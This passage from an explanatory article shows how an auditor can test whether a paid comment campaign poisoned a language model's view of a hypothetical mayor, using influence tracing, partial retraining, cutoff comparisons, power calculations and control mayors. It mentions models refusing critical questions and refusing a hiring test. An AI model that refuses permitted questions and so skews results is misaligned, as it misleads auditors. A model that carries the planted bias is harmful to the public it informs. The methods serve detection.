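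Influence estimates can also understate the effect of repeated claims, which matters more for campaigns than for most other uses. In the earlier counting example, "honest" follows "Mayor Tarrant is" in 64 of 100 cases, and 60 of those are paid comments. Removing one comment lowers the share from 64% to 63/99, or 63.6%. Adding up that effect for all 60 gives a drop of about 22 percentage points, but removing all 60 together lowers the share to 10%, a drop of 54 points. Each comment looks unimportant because the other 59 contain the same claim. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the scores of single documents don't add up to the effect of a group. They also describe an experiment in which removing the 10% of documents ranked most responsible for toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%.

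A ranking for a single answer also tends to favour documents with similar wording over documents with similar meaning, according to *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026). Quirke and colleagues' software partly remedies this. The auditor generates many answers, has a second model score each one for the trait of interest, and traces the scores instead of any particular sentence. In 2025, Jaburi and others used this method to find the training examples behind a model's harmful behaviour. Nobody seems to have tried it on a model's opinion of a person, but valence, or how favourably an answer describes the person, would fit the method well.

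### Retraining without the campaign

Removing the campaign's text and training again is the only direct test of whether the model's judgment would have differed without it. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much for most auditors, so Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated only short stretches of training. They started from saved checkpoints of two Olmo 2 models, swapped out the documents they suspected of teaching certain facts, and trained on the rest in the original order for 150 or 500 steps. They also repeated the same stretch without swapping any documents.

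Identical runs gave slightly different models, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to small variations in how the processors divide up the work, so they ran each version five times. An auditor who retrained once with Tarrant's comments and once without them could mistake this noise for an effect of the comments. The researchers also checked facts they hadn't targeted, and the models' accuracy on those barely changed.

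When the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, the models' accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, up to 44% of the data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for facts in Persian. A model could still recall many facts after researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves.

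Removing too much text distorts a campaign audit as badly as removing too little. The campaign will seem harmless if the auditor misses the reworded comments. But deleting everything about Tarrant also removes the independent articles, so the change in the model's judgment no longer measures the campaign's effect alone. Deletions can also change the model's judgments of other people. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar effect with cities, where a model that had lost its text about Warsaw got better at naming the capital of the Czech Republic because "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague".

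Most of these experiments concern facts, but one comes closer to testing a judgment. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and the retrained models relied less on gender stereotypes. A similar test for Tarrant would replace the paid comments with neutral ones of the same length. The test would cover only one stretch of training, so any comments the model had processed earlier would still affect it.

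Unlearning takes less compute than retraining, but Matlin and colleagues consider it an imperfect substitute, partly because it can remove related knowledge along with the target.

### Comparing cutoffs and switching off search

An auditor without access to the weights or the corpus can compare two models from the same developer, one whose training data ends before the campaign and one whose data ends after it, as suggested earlier for review-bombed games. Both models need to answer with search off, or the older one could look up the new comments. Search can usually be turned off through a developer's programming interface, but a consumer chatbot may search without being asked.

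If Tarrant gets more favourable answers only when search is on, the likely source is a web page, and she doesn't need to continue the training comparison. If she gets them with search off, and only from the newer model, training is the better explanation.

Other differences between the two models could explain the change. The auditor can check for this by comparing two models whose data both end before the campaign. If the later model favours Tarrant more than the earlier one does, the campaign can't be the reason for that increase. A name-swapping audit is less useful because it can show that a model treats Tarrant differently from other mayors, but not when the difference arose. Developers' stated cutoffs are approximate, so the auditor should avoid models whose cutoff falls within a few months of the campaign.

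### An audit of Mayor Tarrant

Suppose a leaked invoice shows when the firm posted its 2,000 comments, and the auditor has models from before and after. Both models answer prompts such as "Would Odile Tarrant make a good guest speaker on public ethics?", and for each prompt a judge picks the answer more favourable to her. If nothing has changed, the judge should pick the newer model's answer about 50% of the time.

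The auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, with 80% power, which means it finds a real rise of this size four times in five. The number of prompts required is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 780 prompts, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

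The prompts also have to be independent. If the auditor writes 10 questions and rewords each 20 times, the 200 prompts contain much less information than 200 separate questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between rewordings of the same question, they are worth only about 19:

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 19

A judge that makes mistakes further raises the number of prompts the auditor needs. If a language model picks the right answer 85% of the time, a true rate of 60% is measured as 57% (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), and the auditor needs about 400 prompts instead of 194. The auditor should measure the judge's error rate by having people label a random sample of the pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. The judge could also be biased toward the newer model's style, which would look like a rise in Tarrant's reputation.

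Refusals can make a model's favourability towards Tarrant seem to rise when it hasn't. Suppose neither model favours Tarrant more, so the newer one would win 50 of 100 pairs, but it has started to refuse questions that invite criticism. If its refusals remove 20 of the pairs it would have lost, it wins 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%. The auditor should report refusals separately and check whether the result still holds when they are counted as ties.

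The format of the questions can even reverse a result. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of gender bias on ten recent models. When the models had to choose between equally good job candidates, they mostly favoured women, but their free writing followed stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused the entire hiring test. Two other tests found almost nothing because most models nearly always gave a neutral answer. Rankings of the models from different tests agreed no better than chance. An audit of Tarrant should use several formats and report the results of each separately. Neutral answers wouldn't prove that the campaign failed.

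#### Control mayors

Suppose the newer model wins 118 of the 194 pairs, or 61%. If each pair were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would come up only about three times in a thousand. That would be strong evidence only if the newer model doesn't describe mayors more favorably in general.

To find out, the auditor puts the same prompts to both models about 99 other mayors. These mayors should have no known campaign, and before Tarrant's they should have resembled her in town size, time in office and the amount written about them online. Suppose the newer model wins 55% of their pairs on average, and five of the 99 score at least as high as Tarrant. Counting her, that is six of 100 mayors, so the chance of a result like hers without a campaign is about 6%. Her result no longer passes the 5% test, and about half of her apparent rise probably came from a change in how the model writes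 about mayors.

Comparing Tarrant with control mayors can't rule out the effect of news about her, such as reports that she exposed a bribery scheme in the same month as the campaign. The auditor would have to look for such coverage and, if the corpus is open, remove the comments while keeping the articles.

#### Testing many people at once

An auditor without a leaked invoice might instead test a long list of politicians for unexplained changes in the model's judgments. At the 5% level, testing 1,000 politicians whom no campaign has affected would produce about 50 false alarms. If the list also includes 10 whom a campaign did affect, a test that detects 80% of real effects should flag eight of them, so only about eight of the 58 flagged names would be correct.

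The auditor could require a stricter significance level, 0.05 / 1,000, but this would take about 600 prompts per person. Testing everyone with 194 prompts and then retesting the 58 flagged people with new ones takes fewer prompts overall. The retest should flag two or three of the false alarms again, along with about six of the eight real cases. Those results would show only that the model's answers had changed, so the auditor would still need outside evidence of a campaign.

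An auditor should publish the prompts, the control mayors, the scoring method and the treatment of refusals before collecting any answers. An auditor who instead tries five independent scoring methods, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports the best result has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding an effect that isn't there. Anyone can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results as exploratory.

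### What developers have to disclose

Outside auditors can't search a commercial training corpus, even under EU law. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) examines the summary that the EU's AI Act has required from providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the official template, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the requirement began.

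If Brackwater's news site is on such a list, the auditor knows that the developer scraped it. The list doesn't show whether the comments survived extraction and filtering, or how often the model trained on them. If the site isn't on the list, it may have been too small to include, or the developer may have gotten its pages from a public dataset such as Common Crawl. The auditor can check which of the site's pages Common Crawl saved.

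Regulators can find out more than outside researchers can. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The replies go to the regulator, so they don't give outside researchers a corpus to search.

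Developers could help auditors without publishing their data. Liu and colleagues note that their tracing tool would work for any model whose provider has access to its full training data. A company could tell an auditor how many times "Brackwater is lucky to have her" occurs in its corpus and on which domains. The auditor would have to trust the answer, but could test whether the company's counts are plausible by also submitting phrases that are frequent in Common Crawl and newly invented ones.
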